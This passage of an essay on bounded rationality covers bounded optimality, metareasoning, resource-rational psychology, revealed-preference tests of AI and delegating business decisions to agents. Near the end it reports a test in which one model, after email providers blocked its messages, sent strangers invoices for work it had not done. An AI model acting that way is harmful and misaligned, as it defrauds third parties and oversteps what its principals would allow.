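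The same arithmetic applies when the analysis only works out what the buyer's existing data imply. Orthodox theory does not cover this case because, as Doyle notes, it requires an agent to believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which would leave the agent nothing to work out. A type II agent has to treat the result of a calculation as unknown until it has done the calculation.

### Right answers that arrive too late

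Many early AI researchers ignored the time that deliberation takes. They aimed to build programs with what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, meaning that the programs eventually return the choice that would have been right when deliberation began. This standard does not account for changes in the world during deliberation. A calculatively rational chess program will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose the game.

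John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought researchers should first show what machines could do in principle and worry about speed later. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right about the field's early years. But they suspect, though they say they haven't proved, that a design meant for unlimited time is a poor starting point for one that has to work quickly.

Engineers can also let the program control its own computation, which is called metareasoning. This works best with "anytime" algorithms, which produce an answer early and improve it for as long as they run. A chess program might search one move ahead, then two, then three, so it always has a move to play. A metareasoning rule stops the search when looking further ahead is unlikely to improve the move enough to justify the time.

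Perfect metareasoning would meet Good's standard by finding the best sequence of computations for every decision, but finding that sequence is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem. If the purchasing agent spent 20 working out whether to run an analysis worth 22, it would gain almost nothing. Deciding beforehand whether to consider that question would also cost something. Practical systems therefore use simple stopping rules, though Russell and Subramanian see no reason to suppose that these rules are optimal.

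### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian propose judging an agent by its program. They call the agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run.

Their definition has a few parts. A machine M can run a certain set of programs, L_M. At each moment, a program l receives an observation, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while it is still calculating. Running l on M in an environment E produces a history of events, and a utility function chosen by the designer scores that history. The score is V(l, M, E). If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is

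l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M,

where "argmax" means the program that gives V its highest value.

The definition doesn't need a separate penalty for computing time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. If the agent is still comparing suppliers when B's offer expires, the lost profit lowers V. The program doesn't have to contain the utility function or reason about utilities.

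There is usually no perfectly rational program for a machine with limited computing, but there is always a best one. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, so at least one must do as well as any other. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and one or more of them will have the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian have not identified which.

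Judging whole programs rather than individual decisions also changes what counts as a mistake. A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes play a losing move that a longer search would have avoided. That move is not evidence against the program if searching longer in all such positions would have lost more games on time than it saved.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian considered a simple kind of agent to show that engineers can build bounded-optimal ones. The agent has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality, and runs some of them in a fixed order. When time runs out, it acts on the recommendation of the best procedure that has finished.

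In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the agent should run only the slowest. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing, and running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better. An agent that is uncertain about its deadline therefore has a reason to have a quick answer ready.

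Russell and Subramanian then simulated a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and the machine has to deal with each one before the next arrives. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, a misread one scores 0, and the machine can also reject a letter for a score in between. They gave the machine 40 neural networks, with the slower ones being more accurate, and calculated the best sequence in which to run them.

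At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. It rejected fewer letters because a quick network had usually produced an answer before a slow one finished. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. The result depends on an assumed relation between running time and accuracy, so the gain in a real sorting office might be larger or smaller. The method matters more than the 7 per cent because it finds the best sequence for whatever running times and qualities an engineer measures.

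### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster processor can make a different program the best. Computer scientists met a similar problem when they compared ordinary algorithms, and they dealt with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same in a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is some constant k such that

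V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above some minimum. Here V\* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast or with k times the memory. In other words, the program would match any rival if it had a machine better by a fixed factor. This means little if k is enormous.

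The looser standard lets engineers build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 time unit, then the best for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. If the procedures are optimal, this program does at least as well on a machine four times as fast as a program designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine. Suppose the deadline is t. The first number on the list that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs through that one take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast will finish them by t.

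The program still needs a stopping condition. A signal that time is up is enough, but without one the designer has to supply an aspiration level like Simon's.

### Charging for departures from a default

Another group of researchers measures an agent's limits in units of information. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, begin with a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each act before the agent has considered the case in front of it. Thinking about the case changes these probabilities to a new policy p. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

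D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)),

which is zero when the agent keeps to its default and grows as it moves away. The agent maximises

E[U] − (1/β) D(p‖p₀),

where β measures how cheaply it can process information. At the maximum, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one act to another, so U(a) − (1/β) log(p(a)/p₀(a)) must be the same for every act. Solving for p gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z,

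where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes perfectly rational.

For example, suppose two acts have utilities of 1 and 0 and the default gives each a probability of one half. The agent chooses the better act with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 5. The change from the default is about 0.16 bits of information when β is 1 and 0.94 bits when β is 5. A good default can replace some of this processing. If the default already gives the better act a probability of 0.9, the agent chooses it with probability 0.96 even when β is 1.

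An agent can follow this policy without examining every option. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the agent draws options at random from its default and accepts each with a probability that rises with the option's utility. They tested this on a million options. The number the agent had to inspect depended on β and on how common good options were, but not on the total. The method is a form of satisficing in which the threshold for "good enough" is partly random.

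This theory judges a whole policy, and solving its formula is much easier than searching through programs. However, the divergence is only a stand-in for the computing resources actually used. Gottwald and Braun justify it by arguing that the use of any resource must increase with the amount of information processed. But two tasks that need the same amount of information can take very different amounts of work. If the default gives two suppliers equal probability, choosing the correct one never takes more than one bit, but finding out which one is correct could take a second or a month.

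### How language models spend their reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token they produce, which is a word or fragment of a word, takes time and costs money. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of runs that used it, and that higher effort settings often improved accuracy only slightly. Good's problem arises whenever such a model must either continue reasoning or answer.

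Some developers build the trade-off into training. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues, who reward a piece of reasoning z about a question x by

log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer y, and γ is the penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.001, reasoning that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the reward only if it uses fewer than about 1,390 tokens. For a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, the limit is about 54 tokens. Models trained with this reward learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

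Dividing a budget among several problems appears to be harder. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question was marked with its point value, and all the questions in an exam shared one token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, and the points had almost no effect on how many tokens each question received. In one set of ten-question exams, 32 per cent of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. When told to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not direct it to the more valuable ones. In many of these exams the question order was random and unrelated to the points, so following it is hard to defend as a sensible shortcut.

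Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each contest had six problems and one shared budget. They compared each model's score with the score it would have had under the best division of the budget, which they calculated from the model's own success rates on single problems. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This is a harsh test because the calculation uses information about how much computing each problem needs, which the model has to work out during the contest.

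Wang and colleagues' experiment with simple scheduling rules is fairer, because the rules used only information available during the contest. One rule made the agent try every problem briefly before spending more on any of them. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average in programming contests from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10 on the same tight budget. The original agent was therefore not bounded-optimal for these contests by Russell and Subramanian's definition, since a slightly different program did much better with the same resources. But the rule lowered another model's average in mathematics from 4.48 to 4.04. Wang and colleagues suggest that brief attempts help in programming because running the code shows which problems deserve more work.

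The program around a model matters as well as the model. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) argues that two agents built on the same model can have the same abilities but need very different numbers of model calls or memory operations, with a gap that widens as tasks grow. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent with an explicit step for deciding what work to do next beat more direct designs on four benchmarks with three frontier models. It also used more of its budget than the others, so better decisions may explain only part of its lead.

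### Bounded resources as a standard of correctness

Programmers normally call software correct if it gives the right output, and treat the time and memory it uses as a separate matter. Foster argues that this separation does not suit agents. Drawing on Simon, Foster proposes calling an agent's behaviour correct if its decisions were reasonable given the information and resources it had at the time. Each decision then includes how much computation, money and human attention to use in making it.

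"Reasonable" is too vague for a test, so Foster suggests several more exact criteria. One is a limit on regret, which is the gap between the agent's result and that of an ideal policy with full information. In the supplier example, a fully informed buyer would earn 92 on average and a buyer who orders from B without analysis earns 70, so the regret is 22, which is also the most the analysis is worth. If the analysis costs 25, the buyer is right to skip it and accept the regret, and a developer who treated the regret as a fault would encourage the agent to waste money. Another criterion is a satisficing threshold adjusted for the agent's resources, which avoids this problem but requires someone to choose the threshold.

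A standard that allows for limited resources can be too lenient. If an agent uses up its whole budget on the first five problems, leaving the sixth blank is the best it can then do. Its mistake was how it used the budget earlier, so a fair test has to cover the whole run. Foster also thinks that some limits should not depend on the agent's judgement. For example, a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent should enforce a spending cap before the money is gone.

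### Who finds the best program?

The main objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program is hard, and usually much harder than choosing an act. Even for Russell and Subramanian's simple sequences, their method for general deadlines becomes slow when the procedures have long running times. John Binder showed that an algorithm that can learn about the deadlines only by looking up one probability at a time may need exponentially many lookups. For a program as complicated as a language model, nobody knows how to find the best version or how to recognise it.

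The usual reply is that designers, a training process or evolution can do the searching beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to. Psychologists who explain human behaviour as resource-rational often rely on a similar idea. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 on finding a purchasing program that earns 2 more per order. The search pays for itself after 5,000 orders, though it would not have been worth the money for a single order. Metareasoning lacks this advantage when the agent has to repeat it for every decision.

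Doyle's distinction between explicitly and implicitly rational choices supports this reply. A choice is explicitly rational if the agent calculates and compares its options, and implicitly rational if the agent simply does what is best. A soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell is usually choosing well, and stopping to calculate could be fatal. Similarly, an agent can run the best program without knowing that it is the best.

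There is some evidence that agents can learn to use limited computing well. Russell and Subramanian proved that if an agent learns its decision procedures from examples, the resulting program will probably fall short of the best one by no more than ε + 2ε_q, where ε is the largest shortfall in any learned procedure and ε_q is the largest error in estimating how good the procedures are. If both are 0.01, the program's shortfall is at most 0.03. More recently, in *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to decide whether to attempt it. On tight budgets, this raised mathematics scores by up to 417 per cent over the best alternative built on the same model. Training therefore improved the kind of budgeting that Fan and colleagues found to be poor, but this does not show that the resulting program is close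 to the best one.

The reply works less well when the environment changes. Russell and Subramanian assume in their proof that future cases will resemble the training cases, and they admit that this assumption is too restrictive. If the market for parts changed after 1,000 orders, the firm in the example would have recovered only 2,000 of its 10,000. An agent that keeps learning while it works also does part of the search itself, and the time this takes lowers V like any other delay.

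The objection is therefore stronger against bounded optimality as a design method than as a definition. Engineers can rarely find the best program, but they can run two programs on the same machine in the same environment and see which has the higher V.

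## How scientists use rationality to explain behaviour

Engineers can compare two programs by running both, but scientists usually have a single system to explain, such as a person, an animal or a trained model. They often start by assuming that the system is rational and then work out what it would do. This assumption is a hypothesis, true or false depending on whether its predictions hold up. It is useful only if it leads to predictions that the scientists could not have made without it.

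### Predicting a system from its knowledge and goals

Engineers could already describe a computer as circuits, as operations on bits or as a program that manipulates symbols. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Allen Newell added the knowledge level, which describes the machine as an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. Under the one law that governs its behaviour, the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. An observer who knows the agent's goals and knowledge can therefore predict its actions without seeing the program.

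Newell thought that describing agents only by what they know and want, which he called the knowledge level, was often a poor approximation. It predicts that people can find their own bedrooms, but not whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Sometimes it gives no prediction at all. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must send her lover through one of two doors, to either a tiger or a rival who will marry him. An observer who knew everything the princess knows and wants still could not predict which door she would choose. Newell therefore proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out to be wrong.

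Daniel Dennett had been developing a similar idea since *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the system was built to do, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance, which Levine recommends for AI agents, treats the system as rational. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, the observer can predict that a chess program will not take a knight if it knows that it would lose a rook by doing so. Even when this method can't identify a single move, it may reduce a long list of legal moves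 to about half a dozen.

Dennett also considered whether the method would turn everything into an agent. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and the desire to match. Similarly, if a purchasing script always orders from supplier A, saying that it is fond of A doesn't help us predict anything more. If an agent instead changes supplier when the odds or the profits change, we may be able to use its beliefs and goals to predict orders that we couldn't predict from any list of its past orders.

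Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. If they did not also see the broker as an agent, they would miss that countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

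### Rational analysis

The intentional stance gives little guidance on exactly which goals and beliefs to assume. The psychologist John Anderson introduced a more precise method, rational analysis, in 1990. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, lists six steps, which his work on human memory illustrates:

1. Specify the goal. Memory should supply the facts a person needs now without wasting time on the others.
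2. Model the environment. The model gives the probability that a person will need a particular fact, based on when and how often the person needed it before.
3. Assume as little as possible about the mind's limits. Anderson assumed only that memories become available one after another.
4. Derive the best behaviour.
5. Compare it with what people do in experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and try again.

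To illustrate the fourth step, suppose that finding a needed fact is worth 20 and examining any one memory takes effort worth 1. If p is the probability that the person needs a memory, examining it is worthwhile only when 20p is greater than 1. The best system therefore examines the most probable memories first and stops when p falls to 0.05. People usually need again what they have needed recently or often, so this analysis correctly predicts that they recall such things faster and more reliably.

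Anderson kept the third step small because psychologists cannot observe mental mechanisms directly. He complained that they were picking mechanisms from an "infinite grab bag" to fit each set of experiments. Goals and environments seemed easier to identify. But when he studied how people sort things into categories, he found that the best behaviour is sometimes impossible for any brain.

Suppose a person wants to learn which insects sting. An ideal reasoner would consider every way to sort the insects seen so far into groups and update the probability of each grouping after every new insect. Ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the number grows rapidly. Anderson suggested that people commit to the most probable grouping after each insect. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) describes how Sanborn and colleagues criticised this shortcut as arbitrary and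 compared it with others. People's answers best fitted a method that keeps one grouping at a time but picks it at random, in proportion to its probability. This explains why people, unlike the ideal reasoner, give answers that depend on the order in which they see the examples, and why about 10 per cent of people choose a grouping that has a 10 per cent chance of being right.

### Counting the cost of thought

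Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build such limits into the hypothesis from the start. The scientist states the problem that the mind has to solve, then proposes which mental operations it can use and what each one costs. The next step is to find the method that makes the best use of them:

h\* = argmax (E[u(result)] − E[cost]), over all methods h that the brain can carry out.

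Here u(result) is the utility of the judgement or decision the method produces, and the cost covers the time and mental resources the method uses. The scientist compares this method with people's behaviour and revises the assumptions if the two do not match. The approach applies bounded optimality, the engineers' standard for programs, to the human mind.

Lieder and Griffiths note that researchers use several names for this principle, including computational rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi quote Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum's 2015 definition of that term, which applies to machines as well as people. The definition is close to Good's type II rationality, which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses.

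### Anchoring as a good use of time

When people estimate a quantity, they tend to stay too close to the number they started from, even when that number is arbitrary. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) suggest that this anchoring bias may be a rational use of limited time. In their model, the mind begins at the starting number and adjusts its estimate in a series of partly random steps. With enough steps, the starting number would no longer affect the estimate. But the estimate becomes reasonably accurate long before then, so a person whose time is valuable may do best to stop while it is still biased.

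A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a supplier asks 150 for a part with a fair price of 100. The buyer starts from 150, and each round of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. Each unit of error costs the buyer 1. The first round reduces the error from 50 to 40, so it is worth 10. The second is worth 8, and each later round is worth less. If a round costs 2, the buyer should stop after eight rounds, with an estimate of about 108. If a round costs 5, the buyer should stop after four, at about 120. A buyer who started from 50 would stop at about 92 in the first case and 80 in the second. Real buyers do not know how large their remaining error is, but they could learn from experience roughly how many rounds are worth the effort.

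On this explanation, people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for error is high. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. They controlled what participants knew, set the penalties for time and error separately, and let participants spend as long as they liked on each estimate. Both predictions held in two experiments. The direction of these changes is fairly weak evidence, because people might hurry under time pressure even if they were not making the best use of their time. The stronger evidence is that participants' trade-off between speed and accuracy was close to the best possible. A related model, in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, accounts for ten anchoring phenomena, so it is harder to dismiss as an explanation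 invented to fit one result.

Researchers using the same approach have also found people falling short. Lieder and Griffiths cite work on quick visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right. In these tasks people gathered more evidence than the best policy would, although psychologists often say that people think too little before deciding.

### Testing whether any utility function fits

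Each of these explanations assumes a particular goal. Economists can also test choices without assuming one, by checking whether any utility function could explain them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends such tests for AI systems because they require only the system's own choices, not a list of correct answers.

For example, suppose a buyer has 10 to spend on two kinds of part and places two orders at different prices. The notation (2, 4) means two of the first part and four of the second.

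| | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Second order | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In the first order, the buyer could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left to spend on more parts. It bought (2, 4) instead, so it apparently prefers (2, 4). The second order implies that it prefers (4, 2).

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in a buyer's choices. If a buyer chooses bundle x when it could have afforded y, the choice reveals that x is at least as good as y. If it also chooses y when it could have afforded z, the two choices together reveal that x is at least as good as z. GARP requires that if x is revealed to be at least as good as z, directly or through a chain of such choices, the buyer never chooses z when x would have cost less.

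Afriat's theorem, from 1967, is a representation theorem, a proof that choices obey certain axioms exactly when they can be described as maximising some objective. It states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that is continuous, rises with the quantity of each good, and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. This is the case exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of orders s and t,

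uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle in order t, and λₜ is roughly the utility of one more unit of money at the time of that order. In the example, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂). This is impossible because both λs are positive, so no such utility function can explain the two orders.

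GARP gives only a pass or a fail. Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how serious a failure is. It is the largest fraction e for which the choices are consistent when every budget used in the comparisons is multiplied by e. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. If e is above 0.8, both rejected bundles still cost less than the reduced budget, and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, neither costs less than the reduced budget and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8. A dealer could in principle buy (4, 2) at the first prices for 8 and sell it to this buyer at the second prices for 10, then do the reverse with (2, 4), making a profit of 4 on sales of 20.

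Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the buyer spent. This would happen if the second order were for 3⅓ of each part, which would have cost 10 at the first prices. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem with probability 1, if the buyer spends its whole budget and considers each order separately.

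In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave such a test to GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They had it divide budgets in problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that the model's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since researchers have tested much newer models.

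Even at the time, a high score on such a test was not strong evidence of careful choice. A buyer that spent its whole budget but chose at random would contradict itself on the two orders above only one time in nine, and its average index would be about 0.98. Chen and colleagues used more budgets than this, and Andrews accepts that their tests were sensitive enough for their purposes. But a buyer that always spent half its money on each part would score 1 with any number of budgets, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets, which is much easier with language models than with people.

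### Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

GARP can detect a contradiction only because it limits what the utility function may depend on. If the buyer in the example enjoyed owning whichever part was more expensive, or if its tastes changed between the two orders, both choices could be sensible. Critics of rational explanations raise the same problem as in Allais's case, that a theorist can always find some goal or drawback that would justify the behaviour. Critics of arguments about advanced AI raise a similar objection.

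In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to test a rule about cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". With A, K, 4 and 7 showing, logic requires turning over the A and the 7, because only they could break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 4. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, describe how Oaksford and Chater later explained such choices as sensible attempts to reduce uncertainty. The same choices looked rational when judged against this new goal. Pothos and Pleskac ask whether it is useful to judge behaviour by a standard that keeps changing.

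The best reply is that scientists should fix the goals and costs before they see the behaviour they want to explain. For example, a scientist might infer from a few orders that a purchasing agent has the cautious buyer's utilities, and predict that it will switch to B once B's chance of success rises above 0.88. If the agent does not switch until 0.95, the prediction has failed. The scientist may then propose that the agent also dislikes changing suppliers, but must test this on new orders.

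Psychologists have found several ways to set their assumptions independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Critics called the early memory models "just-so stories" because nobody had checked whether real environments matched the models' assumptions. Anderson and Schooler therefore studied headlines in the *New York Times*, reasoning that a reader who sees a word in a headline has to remember what it refers to. Words recurred in roughly the pattern that the model assumed. Later work with Twitter and Reddit posts led researchers to change the model, and the new version made precise predictions about further experiments. In a study of a fast-paced video game, researchers measured how precisely people moved in simple tasks and used the results to predict differences in how they played. The anchoring experiments went further, because the experimenters set the penalties themselves.

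The case for a rational explanation is weaker when nobody can directly measure the mental effort it assumes. Anderson worried that assumptions about mental limits would give theorists too much freedom, and the insect example shows why. In simulations by Icard, which Fleig-Goldstein describes, keeping two groupings in mind gave slightly better predictions than keeping one. People seem to keep only one, which would be the best policy if the effort of keeping a second were equivalent to more than about 1 to 2 per cent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. However, Icard inferred the amount of effort from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

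Fleig-Goldstein defends such inferences by comparing them with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers trusted Newton's theory of gravity enough to treat irregularities in the orbit of Uranus as signs of an unseen planet. Similarly, a gap between optimal and actual behaviour may reveal a hidden limit of the mind. But astronomers could then look for Neptune through a telescope. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a newly proposed limit must also improve predictions in other areas, and says that this has yet to be shown for the effort of keeping extra groupings in mind.

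The reply is therefore a better defence of particular models than of the general claim that people are resource-rational. If a model fails, its supporters can always look for another demand on mental resources to explain the behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present their approach mainly as a way to build models that experiments can test.

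## What businesses need from a rational agent

When a firm or a customer delegates a decision to an agent, they need it to choose as they would want, often without anyone checking the choice first. A firm that gives a purchasing agent the wrong goals gets the wrong parts and has to pay for them, whereas a psychologist who assumes the wrong goals gets a wrong prediction and can revise the model.

An agent can be worth using even if it chooses less well than its principal could. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), who study AI agents as market participants, expect demand for them to depend on how users weigh decision quality against effort saved. If choosing a supplier takes the buyer an hour worth 10, an agent whose choice earns the buyer 5 less is still worth using as long as it costs less than 5 to run.

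### Machina economicus

Parkes and Wellman's synthetic *homo economicus*, which they called *machina economicus*, is a natural starting point for business agents because economists already had a theory of how such an agent would buy, sell and bargain. Naudé expects AI agents to come closer to this ideal than people do, because machines have fewer computational limits and engineers can give them ways to correct their errors. A machine may therefore unlearn a bias that a person would keep for life. So far this has happened only in part. Fan and colleagues, for example, found that reasoning models budget poorly.

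A business would need more than perfect consistency from an agent. *Homo economicus* maximises its own utility, whereas an agent that buys for a firm should serve the firm. The firm therefore has to build its preferences into the agent, even though it may never have written them down.

### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using data to estimate something the decision-maker does not know, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time. Judgement means working out how much each possible result is worth. They argue that machines supply the prediction and people supply the judgement, and that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

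How much judgement a choice requires depends on the forecast. If the forecast gives B a 0.8 chance of delivering, the agent has to know whether its buyer is risk-neutral or cautious. If the chance is 0.95, the agent doesn't need to know this, because either kind of buyer would choose B. With a perfect forecast, it would need to know only that the buyer prefers a profit of 100 to one of 60, and either to a loss. Better prediction can therefore reduce the need for judgement within a single decision, even if it leads a firm to make many more decisions.

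The division also becomes less clear when machines predict people's judgements. If a firm asks an agent to "find a reliable supplier at a good price", the agent has to estimate how much profit the firm would give up for reliability. It can get this wrong even if it forecasts B's deliveries very accurately.

### Small worlds and open-ended work

Savage thought his theory applied to "small worlds", where someone can list every option, state and outcome in advance, and was less useful in large ones. Naudé explains, using two proverbs from Savage, that people can always look before they leap in a small world but have to cross some bridges when they come to them in a large one. The choice between suppliers A and B is a small world with two options and two states. Its decision table has no column for a port strike that stops both suppliers, or for a new design that makes the part unnecessary.

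Naudé concluded in 2023 that expected-utility methods restrict AI to narrow applications, and that all AI systems at the time operated in small worlds. If so, concerns about whether AI shares human values might be less urgent, and Naudé suggested treating the remaining problems as ordinary safety issues. Naudé cites a study by Kuriksha that illustrates how narrow a learned skill can be, in which simulated agents were trained to decide how much to save. Agents that had learned to save well when wealth was low saved badly in an environment where it was high, and vice versa.

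This description of AI systems is now out of date. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its office and decided it would not hire the model for a real vending business. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced that October by Mazeika and colleagues, gives agents real paid freelance projects, whose possible outcomes nobody lists in advance. It measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

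Savage's point about the theory holds up better against this than Naudé's point about the machines. An agent built on a language model can finish a freelance project without drawing up a table of states and outcomes, so its success does not show that such a table would have worked. But that success does mean a firm can no longer assume that its agents will stay in worlds small enough for someone to have foreseen the consequences.

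A freelance project also comes with a client's brief, which supplies part of the judgement. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with almost no brief. The company gave seven leading models 300 dollars and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. None earned any revenue, but this is weak evidence, since few human businesses earn anything in their first three days. It is more worrying that Qwen 3.8, after email providers blocked its messages, sent strangers invoices for 12,431 dollars for work it had not done, pursuing its goal in a way no honest owner would have wanted. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once.

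Even for work with a clear brief, a success rate does not tell a firm whether to delegate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail score leaves out the value of what the agent puts at risk, the cost of stepping in, and rare but very large losses. Suppose a freelancer charges 60 for a job, an agent costs 2, and checking the agent's work costs 5. A firm that tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails can expect to pay

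2 + 5 + 0.587 × 60 ≈ 42

if the agent succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time. At 2.5 per cent it would pay about 66, more than the freelancer alone. But suppose one failure in ten gets past the check and costs the firm 500. The expected cost with the better agent rises to

7 + 0.587 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 500) ≈ 68,

and the firm should go back to the freelancer. The agent's success rate is the same in both calculations.

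### When the agent should ask

An agent that does not know what its principal wants can often find out by asking. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks its buyer is equally likely to be risk-neutral, so that B is worth 70, or cautious, so that B is worth only 40. A is worth 60 to either buyer. Ordering from B without asking is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 on average, so an agent that cannot ask should order from A. If it asks first, it can order from B for the risk-neutral buyer and from A for the cautious one, which is worth

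0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65.

The question is therefore worth asking if it costs less than 5 in time and annoyance.

This calculation averages over two possible buyers whose utility functions have no common scale. To make them comparable, it expresses each option as the sure profit that the buyer would find equally good. That is reasonable when both possible buyers are the same firm and money means roughly the same to it in either case. It would be harder to defend if the agent were choosing between the interests of two different people.

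The value of asking depends on how sure the agent already is:

| Probability that the buyer is risk-neutral | Best choice without asking | Its value | Value if the agent asks | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| 0.50 | A | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 0.67 | A or B | 60 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | B | 67 | 69 | 2 |
| 0.95 | B | 68.5 | 69.5 | 1 |

If a question costs 2, the agent should ask only when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.9. A new agent might reasonably ask about its first few orders, but one that still asked after a hundred similar orders would be wasting the buyer's time.

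Russell has proposed designing AI systems in general along these lines. The machine would aim to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Naudé cites the AI researcher Rohin Shah's view that such systems would defer to people, ask for clarification and try to learn what people prefer.

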